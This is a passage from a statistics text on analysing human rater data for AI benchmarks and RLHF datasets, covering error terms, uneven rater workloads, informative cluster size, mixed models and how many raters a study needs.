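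The answer is less clear for regions. D3CODE has, on average, fewer than three countries per region. An analysis can treat those countries as fixed if the claim is only about them, but a claim about a whole region also covers countries outside the dataset. *Statistical inferences*, another chapter of the same draft, uses *strata* for groups that are of interest in themselves and *clusters* for groups that represent others. For a claim about a region, both the countries and the raters are clusters.

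Published conclusions are often broader than the analysis supports. Meuffels and van den Bergh give an example from an article van den Bergh co-wrote, which concluded that deaf pupils understand a film better if they read a summary before watching it. The experiment used two films, and its statistical test generalised to other pupils but not to other films. Because the conclusion is in the present tense and covers films in general, the analysis needed to treat the films as a sample. Meuffels and van den Bergh were able to check 34 experiments that used several texts or other language materials per condition, and 32 of them had wrongly treated the materials as fixed.

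One researcher in their review instead stated that the analysis ignored differences between texts and that the results didn't generalise to other texts. That position is consistent, but the reviewers doubted that such limited results can tell us much about a general theory.

The same reading works for sentences about raters:

| Wording | Whom it concerns | Does the choice of raters add error? |
|---|---|---|
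| "In this training set, the under-30 group's labels were 0.2 points higher" | The labels | No |
| "Our ten younger reviewers are stricter than our ten older ones" | Named staff | No |
| "Younger raters find these replies less safe" | Younger raters in general | Yes |
| "Age affects judgements of safety" | People in general | Yes |

By this standard, the question behind *ModelCitizens* is a broad one, and a test that treats its 828 raters as fixed doesn't answer it.

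A p-value also suggests that a paper is claiming something beyond its labels, because a claim about the labels alone leaves nothing to test. Even if the claim covers only the people who took part, attributing a gap between age groups to age requires accounting for differences among raters of the same age, because randomly dividing the same people into groups would also produce a gap. This calls for a permutation test that permutes whole raters, which usually gives about the same p-value as a test of a claim about a wider population of raters.

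Some researchers deny that making a general claim commits them to a matching statistical model. Lakens, to whom Yarkoni replies in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, argues that psychologists start with a theory, derive a prediction and test it, rather than building general laws from particular experiments. This defence rarely fits work on rater groups, where researchers often look for differences without a theory of which group will be harsher. Even when they have a theory about younger adults, its prediction is about younger adults in general, and ten unusually strict people could appear to confirm it by luck.

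### Eight systems, three raters and two error terms

Treating the raters as a sample rather than as the people of interest can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for the same 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale. This fully crossed design gave 290 × 8 × 3 = 6,960 labels. The models' average scores ranged from 3.33 for Grok-4-Fast to 3.67 for Gemma-3-27B.

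To test whether the systems differ, Sadab and Sakhawat used an analysis of variance. Its F-statistic divides the variation between systems by the variation that would arise if the systems were equally good. The denominator is the *error term*, and there are two candidates:

- The **residual** is what remains unexplained in single labels after the analysis has allowed for sentences, systems, raters and the pairings between them.
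- The **system-by-rater interaction** measures how far the raters differ in which systems they prefer.

Each source of variation has a *mean square*. For systems, it is the variance of the eight average scores multiplied by 870, the number of labels per system. Dividing the other mean squares by 870 as well shows how much the averages would vary if the systems were equally good:

| Source | Mean square | Corresponding standard deviation of system averages |
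|---|---|---|
| Systems, as observed | 11.85 | 0.117 |
| Residual | 0.64 | 0.027 |
| System-by-rater interaction | 20.25 | 0.153 |

The observed spread of 0.117 is more than four times what residual noise would produce. It is smaller than the spread that three people's differing tastes would produce. The two tests are:

against the residual: F(7, 4046) = 18.62, p < 10<sup>−16</sup>

against the interaction: F(7, 14) = 11.85/20.25 = 0.59, p = 0.76

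The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom. With eight systems and three raters, systems have 7 and the system-by-rater interaction has 7 × 2 = 14. The residual has 7 × 2 × 289 = 4,046. Adding sentences therefore increases the residual degrees of freedom but not those of the interaction.

The average values of the mean squares explain why the two tests answer different questions. Leaving aside that some systems may do better on some sentences, they are:

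systems: σ²<sub>ε</sub> + 290σ²<sub>sr</sub> + 870σ²<sub>system</sub>

interaction: σ²<sub>ε</sub> + 290σ²<sub>sr</sub>

residual: σ²<sub>ε</sub>

σ²<sub>system</sub> is the variance of the systems' real quality, and σ²<sub>sr</sub> is the variance of raters' personal tastes for particular systems. Dividing the first line by the third gives a large number if either variance is large, whereas dividing it by the second does so only if the systems really differ for raters in general. The mean squares give an estimate of (20.25 − 0.64)/290, or about 0.068, for σ²<sub>sr</sub>. A rater's taste for a particular system therefore typically moves its score by about a quarter of a point, when the best and worst systems are only a third of a point apart.

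Comparisons between pairs of systems change in the same way. When sentences are the unit, 19 of the 28 pairs differ significantly, or 13 after a correction for multiple tests, but none do when raters are the unit. All three raters agreed on which system was better in only five pairs, fewer than the seven expected if each rater had chosen by coin toss.

The winner also depends on which raters are on the panel. Gemma-3-27B is first with all three raters and stays first without the second rater. Without the first rater, Claude-3-Haiku wins. Without the third, Mistral-Large wins and Claude-3-Haiku comes last. The winner therefore changes in two of the three cases, not in all three as the abstract says.

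The raters seem to disagree partly about emojis. One rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. Gemma-3-27B produced about 2.4 more emojis per sentence than Grok-4-Fast, which would add nearly 0.8 points to the first rater's score and almost nothing to the third's.

The result against the residual is still valid for the narrow question of whether these three people, on average, prefer some of the systems. They do, and probably would on another 290 sentences. But a leaderboard that describes only three people is of little use. Sadab and Sakhawat call the interaction the correct error term if the raters are a sample from a population, as they surely are for most readers of a benchmark.

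The second test had too little power to show that the systems are equally good. With three raters, a comparison between two systems has two degrees of freedom, so a difference must be 4.3 standard errors to be significant. For the overall test to be significant, the system averages would have needed a standard deviation of about 0.25, more than twice the observed one. The study is a single preprint about one small benchmark. Its three raters were university-educated volunteers of similar age, so even a broad inference extends only to people much like them.

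### Systems differ within raters, groups between them

Unlike the comparison in the emoji study, a comparison of rater groups usually doesn't need the system-by-rater interaction as its error term, because the two comparisons use raters differently.

The three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, a huge spread compared with the differences between systems. Because each rater scored every system, this general generosity cancels out of a comparison between two systems, but taste for a particular system doesn't. With R raters who each score both systems on *m* items, the variance of the gap is:

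gap between two systems: 2σ²<sub>sr</sub>/R + 2σ²<sub>ε</sub>/(Rm)

The rater variance doesn't appear at all, whereas it is the main source of error in a gap between two groups of raters.

Suppose the generous rater in the emoji study had been a man and the other two women. The man's average would be almost 1.3 points higher than the women's. An analyst who treated the 6,960 labels as independent would find that gap to be more than 40 standard errors. A t-test on the three rater averages, with a single degree of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.19. The interaction between rater and system barely affects this comparison, because averaging over all eight systems evens out each person's likes and dislikes.

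Sadab and Sakhawat attribute 29% of the variance from random sources to differences between raters, which is an intraclass correlation of about 0.3. A correlation that high makes label-level tests of rater groups useless in a dataset with hundreds of labels per person. But three raters are too few to estimate it precisely.

A mixed model of the emoji data therefore needs by-rater slopes for system as well as rater intercepts. The published figures imply that a model with intercepts for raters and sentences, but no system slopes, would still give an F of about 11 for the system effect. That model would treat raters as random but still use the wrong error term.

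Some studies combine the two comparisons by asking whether younger raters favour one chatbot more strongly than older raters do. The analyst can subtract each person's average score for chatbot B from their average for chatbot A, then compare these differences between the age groups. General harshness cancels within each person, but personal taste remains. With *n* raters per group, the variance is then:

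gap between two groups' preferences: 4σ²<sub>sr</sub>/n + 4σ²<sub>ε</sub>/(nm)

The right error term for comparing age groups' preferences between chatbots is the system-by-rater interaction within each group. A dataset can therefore be too small to show which age group is harsher overall, because people differ greatly in harshness, and still be large enough to show that the groups prefer different chatbots.

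## How much should a prolific rater count?

So far, every rater in the running example has supplied 100 labels. Real workloads are less even, because some people leave after one session while others keep going for weeks. When a few prolific raters supply most of the labels, their personal harshness dominates the group averages, which makes the estimated gap less certain. This imbalance can also change what the gap measures if prolific raters judge differently from others.

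### How uneven feedback data are

The best-known figures come from two projects by the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes one in which raters chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. When Anthropic was deciding which of these raters to keep, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers vetted only those 20 or so, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, which favoured people who were already prolific. The pool of raters kept changing, so the 80% applies to that stage of the project, not to the finished dataset.

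The second project was *red teaming*, which means trying to provoke harmful replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 people made 38,961 attacks and rated the success of each of their own attacks from 0 to 4. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else.

Both figures are four years old and describe one company's early practice. Work is divided much more evenly among raters in the newer *Community Alignment* dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In 2025, 3,603 raters in five countries chose their favourite from sets of four responses. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Each conversation contained at most four comparisons, so even the busiest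 rater supplied less than half a percent of the 233,319 total. The division can still be uneven in smaller projects. For *DialFork* (2026), 31 volunteers judged between 5 and 60 conversations each, depending on how much time they had, and several asked for more.

### What uneven workloads do to the standard error

Suppose one rater in each age group gives 550 labels and the other nine give 50 each. Each group still has ten raters and 1,000 labels, though the labels must now come from a larger set of conversations. The variances are still 0.1 between raters and 0.9 for the residual.

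Two labels from one rater have a covariance of rσ², and a rater with *m* labels contributes m(m − 1) such pairs, counting both orders. With N labels in the group, the variance of the label average is:

variance of the label average = [Nσ² + Σm(m − 1)rσ²] / N²

Dividing by σ²/N, the variance for independent labels, gives the design effect for unequal workloads:

design effect = 1 + (Σm²/N − 1)r

The sum Σm² is 550² + 9 × 50² = 325,000, so Σm²/N is 325 and the design effect is about 33. With equal workloads it was 10.9. A similar formula shows how many equally active raters would leave as much uncertainty from differences between people:

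effective number of raters = N² / Σm²

For each age group this is 1,000,000/325,000, or about 3. The standard error of the gap rises from 0.148 to 0.258. An analyst who counts labels still calculates 0.045, so their false-positive rate rises from 55% to about 73%.

By the same arithmetic, the 324 raters in the red-team data are equivalent to at most about 77 equally active ones. That figure assumes that the 50 busiest raters all made the same number of attacks, and that the other 274 all made the same smaller number. Unequal workloads within either group would lower it.

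Counting raters doesn't fully solve the problem if the analyst still compares label averages. In the uneven example, the cluster-robust formula typically gives a standard error of about 0.146, when the correct value is 0.258. The formula uses each rater's distance from the group average, but the prolific rater accounts for 55% of that average, so always looks close to it. The jackknife avoids this by recomputing the gap without each rater in turn, and typically gives about 0.269. The bootstrap also becomes erratic, because the prolific younger rater is missing from about 35% of resamples and appears several times in others.

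Yomakou, Taamouti and Tsyawo (2026), in *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters*, explain why cluster-robust methods can fail even in big datasets. The usual proofs assume that the square of the largest cluster's size becomes negligible compared with the total number of observations as the data grow. If it doesn't, an estimate may not follow a normal distribution, and the usual tests and bootstraps can fail. They report that Chiang, Sasaki and Wang tested for normality in 31 economics articles that used cluster-robust methods and rejected it in 24. Yomakou and colleagues' remedy is to take one average per cluster and weight the averages equally, an approach they develop from an earlier version of that study.

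### An average over labels or an average over raters

Giving raters equal weight reduces the standard error, but it may also estimate a different quantity. The average over labels is the expected value of a label drawn at random from the whole dataset, and that label has a 55% chance of coming from the prolific rater. For the average over raters, we first draw a rater at random and then one of that rater's labels, so the chance falls to 10%.

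The average over labels is the right one for predicting what a model will learn from the data. In RLHF, a *reward model* learns to predict which response raters will choose, and its scores then guide the training of the language model. Bai and colleagues treated all comparisons as "of equal weight". The standard training objective does the same, since it minimises an average over comparisons:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(predicted probability of the chosen response)

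Suppose a prolific rater supplies 55% of the labels and chooses the longer of two responses 80% of the time, while the other nine raters do so 40% of the time. The longer response wins 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 40% = 62% of all comparisons, but only 44% when each rater counts equally. A reward model trained on these labels would tend to favour longer responses, although nine of the ten raters prefer shorter ones. A developer who wants to know what the training data favour should use the 62%, while a researcher who wants to know what people like should use the 44%.

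The two averages differ by an amount that has a simple formula:

label average − rater average = covariance of workload and judgement / average workload

The average over ratings and the average over raters are equal if workload is unrelated to judgement. If the two are related, statisticians say the data have *informative cluster size*, and Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001) proposed a method for this case in *Within-cluster resampling*. The usual example is an experiment in which researchers expose pregnant animals to a toxic substance and check their pups for defects. The most susceptible mothers may lose more pups before birth, so they have small litters with many defects. An average over pups then understates the risk to a typical litter.

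The choice can reverse the direction of an effect. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) gives an example with equal numbers of big and small schools, in which a treatment raises outcomes by 1 in big schools and lowers them by 2 in small ones. The average effect over schools is −0.5. If big schools have four times as many pupils as small ones, the average effect over pupils is +0.4.

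### Why prolific raters might judge differently

Researchers have found several ways workload can depend on the person. Mechanical Turk raters in the red-team project earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewards speed. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some of them reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Bai and colleagues suspected that their most experienced raters drifted towards more esoteric conversations because the instructions discouraged repetition. If so, prolific raters would also be labelling different items from other raters.

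Quality checks can also leave a dataset with many labels from accurate people and few from inaccurate ones. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied three large image-labelling jobs in which the busiest 20% of people did about 90% of the work. In a separate experiment with 1,134 people, they varied the accuracy required for work to be accepted. People below the threshold tended to leave, while those above it kept working at their usual standard.

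Workload can also differ between demographic groups. When Hata and colleagues surveyed people who had done at least 100 tasks, 73% of respondents were women, and long-term workers were older and more often female than workers on the platform in general. These differences make it unsafe to assume that prolific raters judge like everyone else, though they don't show that prolific raters are harsher or more lenient.

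A link between workload and harshness changes a comparison between groups only if it affects the groups differently. If prolific raters are 0.6 points stricter than other raters in both age groups, and workloads are distributed in the same way, both label averages rise by the same amount and the gap doesn't change. If prolific raters are instead 0.6 points stricter only in the younger group, and all other raters have the same average in both groups, the gap is 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 when averaged over labels and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 when averaged over raters.

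### What a mixed model does with a prolific rater

A mixed-effects model chooses the weights itself. Once item differences are removed, a rater's average over *m* labels varies around the group average for two reasons, the rater's own harshness and residual noise. The model gives each rater's average a weight that is the inverse of that variance:

weight = 1 / (σ²<sub>rater</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>/m)

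The prolific rater's weight is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/550) = 9.84, and each of the others has a weight of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/50) = 8.47. The prolific rater's share of the group average falls from 55% to 9.84/(9.84 + 9 × 8.47), or about 11%, and the standard error falls from 0.258 to 0.152. Another 10,000 labels from that rater would hardly raise the share, because they would only give a more precise estimate of one person's harshness.

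If workload and judgement are unrelated, this is the most precise way to combine the raters. If they are related, the model estimates something between the average over labels and the average over raters, and the balance depends on the estimated rater variance. With an intraclass correlation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the prolific rater's share would be 22%, and with a rater variance of zero it would return to 55%. In the example where the prolific younger raters are stricter, the gap is 0.33 averaged over labels and 0.06 averaged over raters. The model's estimate would be about 0.07 with a correlation of 0.1 and about 0.13 with a correlation of 0.01, and its output would not show that these figures depend on the weights.

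Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, note that standard mixed models assume that cluster size is uninformative. They also report a proof by Neuhaus and McCulloch that covers many comparisons between rater groups. In a linear model with a random intercept for each rater, the group coefficient is still consistent if two conditions hold:

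- Workloads are distributed in the same way in both groups.
- Raters with the same workload have the same average deviation from their group's level in both groups.

The survey by Hata and colleagues suggests that the first condition can fail for age or gender. The proof also doesn't cover effects with a random slope across raters, such as a preference between two chatbots. If prolific raters favour one chatbot more strongly than others do, the estimated average preference is generally inconsistent.

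An analyst can add each rater's number of labels to the model as a predictor. Seaman and colleagues point out that cluster size is then uninformative by definition. The group coefficient now compares younger and older raters with the same workload, which may not be what the researcher wanted to know. The analyst also has to model the shape of the relationship correctly, for example whether a rise from 50 to 100 labels matters as much as one from 500 to 550.

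### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the main options to the uneven example, assuming that workload and judgement are unrelated:

| Treatment of the prolific rater | Share of the group average | Correct standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label at equal weight | 55% | 0.258 |
| Cap at 100 labels | 18% | 0.157 |
| Downsample everyone to 50 labels | 10% | 0.154 |
| Weight every rater equally | 10% | 0.153 |
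| Mixed-effects model | 11% | 0.152 |
| Leave the prolific rater out | 0% | 0.162 |

**Capping** limits how many labels one person can contribute. It works best during data collection, because the unused budget can pay for labels from other people. Capping finished data gives a compromise between the two averages, and the limit is arbitrary.

**Downsampling** keeps the same number of randomly chosen labels from each rater. In the example it discards half the labels, yet the standard error is only slightly higher than with equal weights for raters. However, the result depends on which labels are kept. Hoffman and colleagues' within-cluster resampling deals with this by drawing one label per rater, analysing the drawn labels as independent observations, and averaging the estimates over many draws. In the example, the estimate from a single draw would have a standard error of about 0.45, but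 the standard error of the averaged estimate approaches 0.153 as the number of draws grows. *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size* (Lee, Kim and Skinner, 2019) adapts the idea to multilevel models by drawing a fixed number of observations from each cluster.

**Equal weighting** of raters gives each label a weight of 1/m. For a simple average, it gives the same answer as resampling but needs no random draws. It performs badly when many raters have very few labels. The average of a rater's two labels has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, more than five times that of the prolific rater's average, but equal weighting counts both raters the same, while a mixed model would give the rater with two labels less weight.

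Leaving one rater out is more useful as a check than as a remedy. If the prolific rater is 0.6 points stricter than the other nine, removing them lowers the label average by 0.33 points and the rater average by 0.06. A change of 0.33 shows that the result depends on one person. Permanently excluding the rater requires a better reason than strictness, such as evidence of careless work. The check is less useful when 50 people supply most of the data, since removing any one of them changes little.

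Another simple check is to calculate the gap both ways and compare the results. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* recommends this comparison, after noting that no formal test was available. It found that all the large differences between the two estimates were in the same direction, which would be unlikely by chance. A small panel can't provide such evidence. In the uneven example, the two gaps would typically differ by about 0.22 even if workload were unrelated to judgement, because each group has only one prolific rater.

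For a claim about people, weighting raters equally is the safer default when every rater has at least a few dozen labels. The mixed model is better when many raters have only a handful of labels and there is no sign that workload is related to how people rate. If the two methods give different results, researchers should report both.

### The red-team re-analysis

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific raters could explain their results. They had compared four kinds of language model, each in three sizes, and assigned raters to models at random. The models that raters scored as hardest to attack used *rejection sampling*, in which the system generates 16 replies and shows only the two that an automated scorer rates least harmful. The automated scores suggested that larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but the raters' scores showed no clear trend with size.

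For the re-analysis, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model with lme4. In the notation used earlier, it was roughly:

```r
success ~ size * type + intent + platform + (1 | rater)
```

The `size * type` term covers the model's size, its type and the interaction between them. `intent` is an automated score for how harmful the rater's planned attack was, and `platform` records whether the rater came from Mechanical Turk or Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The random intercept allows for raters who are unusually good at provoking harmful replies, or unusually generous in scoring their own success. The researchers fitted the same model to the automated scores and concluded that their main results still held for both outcomes.

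This is reassuring about differences in skill, because the random intercepts would have corrected much of the distortion if the best attackers had happened to face the weakest models. But the paper gives no coefficients or standard errors from the re-analysis, so readers can't see how much the estimates changed.

The model also does less about prolific raters than it seems to. A random intercept reduces their influence on comparisons between people, as in the fall from 55% to 11%. Ganguli and colleagues were comparing language models, and many of those comparisons can take place within one person's attacks. For a rater who divides *m* attacks evenly between two models, the weight of that rater's own comparison is:

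random intercepts only: m / (4σ²<sub>ε</sub>)

with a random slope for model type: 1 / (σ²<sub>slope</sub> + 4σ²<sub>ε</sub>/m)

With only random intercepts, a rater's weight grows in proportion to their number of attacks, so one of the 50 busiest raters, with about 620 attacks, counts about 22 times as much as someone with 28. If the busiest raters attacked in a way that worked unusually well against RLHF models, their results would still dominate the estimate. Replacing `(1 | rater)` with `(1 + type | rater)` would limit their weight and give a more accurate standard error, although some raters may have attacked too few types of model to support the added slopes.

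The re-analysis also can't show whether groups of raters differ. Only 115 of the 324 raters completed the demographic survey, and the researchers collected the answers anonymously, so they could not link a rater's age, gender or ethnicity to that rater's attacks.

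## How many raters are needed, and who should rate which items?

A researcher with money for 2,000 labels can collect 100 from each of 20 people or 10 from each of 200. Spreading the labels over more people is nearly always better for comparing groups of raters, although recruitment costs limit how many people are worth adding. The researcher also has to decide who rates which items, because some assignments make it impossible to distinguish differences between groups from differences between items.

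### More labels can't replace more raters

With *n* raters per group who each supply *m* labels, and with item differences removed, the variance of the gap between two groups is:

variance of the gap = 2(σ²<sub>rater</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>/m)/n

Collecting more labels from the same people shrinks only the residual term. The variance can therefore never fall below 2σ²<sub>rater</sub>/n, however many labels each person gives. In the running example, the rater variance is 0.1 and the residual variance is 0.9:

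| Raters per group | Labels per rater | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.145 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.141 |
| 20 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.109 |

Using twice as many raters, each giving half as many labels, cuts the standard error by about a quarter with the same total number of labels. Doubling the labels per rater hardly reduces it.

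The number of raters a study needs depends on the smallest gap the researcher wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ at the 5% level, the standard error has to be about δ/2.8, which gives:

raters per group = 15.7 × (σ²<sub>rater</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>/m) / δ²

For a gap of 0.2, the formula gives these numbers (a t-test needs about one more rater per group):

| Labels per rater | Raters per group | Total labels |
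|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393 | 786 |
| 10 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 25 | 54 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 43 | 8,600 |
| 350 | 41 | 28,700 |

Going from 25 to 350 labels per rater saves 13 raters per group but takes 26,000 more labels. One label per rater needs the fewest labels, but recruiting and training 786 people for one judgement each would be wasteful. The cheapest number of labels per rater is:

best m = √[(σ²<sub>ε</sub>/σ²<sub>rater</sub>) × (cost of recruiting a rater / cost of a label)]

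If recruiting a rater costs as much as 25 labels, and labels vary 9 times as much within raters as between them (in variance), the most cost-efficient number of labels per rater is √(9 × 25) = 15. Asking each rater for 100 labels would cost about twice as much for the same precision.

These calculations require a value for the rater variance, which researchers rarely know in advance. If the rater variance were 0.3 and the residual variance 0.7, a study with 100 labels per rater would need 121 raters per group instead of 43. A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of the number needed. With ten raters per group, the 95% confidence interval for the variance of raters' averages runs from about 0.57 to 2.2 times the estimate, so if the estimated requirement is 43 raters per group, the true requirement could be anywhere from about 25 to 94.

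When groups of raters differ in size, the smaller group limits how precisely they can be compared. Comparing 10 raters from a minority with 1,000 from the majority is about as precise as comparing 20 with 20.

### Limits on power from few raters or few items

In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny show that power often levels off well below 100% when a study has few people or few materials. They plot the power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation when every participant responds to every target, but each target belongs to only one condition. If people and targets swap places, this becomes a comparison of two rater groups who judge the same items. Their formula then gives the highest power that a study could reach with unlimited items:

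| Raters in both groups together | Raters account for 10% of variance | Raters account for 30% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47% | 19% |
| 32 | 99% | 70% |

Having few items can similarly limit power if the gap varies from item to item, because extra raters don't reduce that variation. Suppose the true average gap is 0.2 and its standard deviation across conversations is 0.5. Power then can't exceed about 20% with ten conversations, or about 98% with 100, however many raters there are.

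If raters and items vary about equally and one sample is much smaller than the other, Judd and colleagues suggest enlarging the smaller one. Other things being equal, they also favour enlarging a sample whose members each belong to only one condition. A study comparing raters from different age groups would therefore recruit more raters, because each rater belongs to one age group.

### What each layout can separate

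A large enough study can still have a layout that hides what the researcher wants to measure:

| Layout | Rater variance | Item variance | Can the group gap be separated from item differences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, with both groups judging each item | Estimable | Estimable | Yes |
| Several items per rater, one rater per item | Estimable | Mixed with the residual | Only if items are assigned at random |
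| Several raters per item, one item per rater | Mixed with the residual | Estimable | Yes, if both groups judge each item |
| One item per rater, one rater per item | Mixed with the residual | Mixed with the residual | Only if items are assigned at random |
| Each group shares its own set of items | Estimable | Estimable within groups | Only if items are assigned at random |

Researchers don't always need to separate the variance between people from other sources of variance. When each person judges a single item that nobody else judges, the labels are independent as long as the people are, so a standard error based on the number of labels is correct. However, the researcher can't learn from this design how much of the variation comes from people.

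Even in a fully crossed design, much of the residual can be raters' personal taste for particular items rather than inconsistency. Judd and colleagues cite a study by Hönekopp in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. General differences between judges accounted for 15% of the variance, differences between faces for 26%, personal taste for particular faces for 33%, and error for the remaining 26%. If each person had judged each face only once, personal taste and error could not have been separated, and the residual would have been 59%.

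Random assignment matters most when groups judge different items. If a researcher divides one pool of images at random between raters in India and Poland, differences between the two sets of images add noise but no bias. CulturalFrames uses images of each country's own customs, so a difference in ratings could come from the raters or the images, and adding more of either would not show which. The analyst would have to assume that the two countries' customs are equally hard to depict well, or have raters from both countries judge some of the same images. Saakyan and colleagues left the dataset out of their search for items on which cultures disagree because it has no such overlap.

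In PRISM, the problem is subtler because raters chose their own subjects. If people who score harshly also tend to start conversations that chatbots handle badly, the estimated rater variance includes both tendencies. If older and younger people ask about different things, a gap in their scores may come from the questions, even in a model with a random effect for rater.

### Batches and linking items

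For groups of raters, the best layout is usually a set of batches that each contain people from both groups. Suppose ten younger and ten older raters each supply 20 labels. The item variance is 0.5, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across items. The formulas in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* give:

| Layout | Different items | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each age group has its own 20 items, drawn at random | 40 | 0.292 |
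| Everyone judges the same 20 items | 20 | 0.204 |
| Every rater has 20 items of their own, drawn at random | 400 | 0.186 |
| Five batches of 20 items, each with two younger and two older raters | 100 | 0.177 |
| Ten batches of 20 items, each with one younger and one older rater | 200 | 0.174 |

Judd and colleagues state that giving every participant different targets is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones, provided that participants and targets keep the same relationship to the conditions. Comparisons between rater groups can't meet this requirement, because an item with a single rater has labels from only one group, so the item's severity no longer cancels out of the gap between groups. If the gap didn't vary between items, giving every rater their own items would be less precise than having everyone judge the same 20 (0.184 against 0.170). With mixed batches, item severity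 still cancels out and the raters cover many items.

Assigning raters to batches at random can leave many batches with nobody from a small group. In the Stanford toxicity data, five people judged each batch. At that batch size, a group that makes up 10% of the pool would be missing from about 59% of randomly assigned batches. Reserving places for each group in every batch would avoid this.

Raters and items should otherwise be assigned to batches at random. If a batch is an existing group, such as one office judging its own users' conversations, Judd and colleagues recommend treating batches as another random factor. The number of batches then also limits statistical power.

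Separate batches also make it harder to compare individual raters. If the people in one batch give lower scores than those in another, they may be harsher, or their items may be worse. Some researchers include *linking items*, which appear in several batches, but a few are rarely enough. If the residual variance is 0.9 and harshness has a standard deviation of 0.32, five linking items give the estimated difference in harshness between two people in separate batches a standard error of 0.6, almost twice the standard deviation of harshness.

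If each batch contains only one age group and items were not assigned at random, the groups can be compared only through the linking items. With ten raters per group, the standard error of that comparison would be about 0.33 for five links and 0.20 for 20. The links should also cover the full range of severity. D3CODE's five control comments would make poor links because they are plainly inoffensive, so harsh and lenient raters should give them nearly the same labels.

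### Few raters in a group

Combining traits often produces small groups. Dividing the 104 remaining raters in DICES-350 by three age bands, two genders and five ethnicities gives 30 cells with an average of 3.5 people each. Testing how traits interact also requires more data. For example, testing whether the gap between men and women differs between two countries takes about four times as many raters as testing for an overall gender gap of the same size.

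With so few people, the usual cluster-robust standard errors are too small. The following rates of false positives are for a balanced comparison in the running example, using the simple correction of G/(G − 1) and the usual threshold of 1.96:

| Raters per group | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 7% |

These figures are in line with simulations in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007). The paper warns of too many false positives with 5 to 30 clusters, and its bootstrap methods could reduce a false-positive rate of 10% to the intended 5%.

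A large comparison group doesn't make up for having few raters in the other group. If three raters belong to a minority and 97 to the majority, the usual cluster-robust test has a false-positive rate of about 22%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three. The jackknife reduces this to about 13%. MacKinnon and colleagues also report that the usual test rejects far too often when either group has few clusters.

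The bootstrap also fails, because three raters can produce only ten different resamples, and one in nine draws contains the same person three times, which leaves no variation within the group. The bootstrap standard error is about 18% too small on average, and it is zero for a group with one rater.

Mixed models have trouble estimating the rater variance when there are few raters. With three raters per group and ten labels each, the estimate is zero about a quarter of the time, as an earlier calculation showed, but with 100 labels each this happens only about 1% of the time. More labels make it easier to detect that raters differ, but they don't make three people more representative. As a rule of thumb, Saakyan and colleagues warn of imprecise estimates and convergence errors when a random effect has fewer than six levels. They treated variables such as conversation type, which had three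 levels in PRISM, as fixed effects, but this option isn't available for raters in a group comparison.

### Partial remedies

With three raters per group, a t-test on rater averages keeps the false-positive rate near 5% if the raters' harshness is roughly normally distributed and equally varied in both groups, but the test has little power. In the running example, the gap would have to be about one point, more than three times the standard deviation of harshness, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

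When three raters are compared with 97, the pooled t-test estimates the spread mostly from the larger group. This works well if the two groups come from equally varied populations. Welch's t-test doesn't assume equal spread, but here it has only about two degrees of freedom.

The *wild cluster bootstrap* keeps every rater in the data and changes the signs of their residuals:

1. Fit a model with no gap between the groups, and compute the residuals.
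2. For each rater, toss a coin. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all that rater's residuals.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values to create a new set of labels.
4. Compute the gap and its cluster-robust standard error from the new labels, and divide one by the other.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these ratios at least as extreme as the real one.

The method often improves on ordinary cluster-robust tests, but six raters allow only 64 patterns of signs. It can also fail badly when one group has very few raters. If one group has a single rater, the version above almost never gives a significant result, while a version that keeps the difference between the groups in the first model gives far too many significant results.

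*Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that the only known analysis of the method with a small, fixed number of clusters requires covariates to be distributed similarly across clusters. A comparison of rater groups seems unlikely to meet that condition, because the covariate of interest is the same for all of one person's labels and differs between groups.

An exact permutation test avoids these approximations. Going from three raters per group to four lowers its smallest possible p-value from 0.1 to about 0.03. Comparing three raters with 97 allows 161,700 arrangements, so much smaller p-values are possible, but the test may reject simply because the three raters come from a more varied population.

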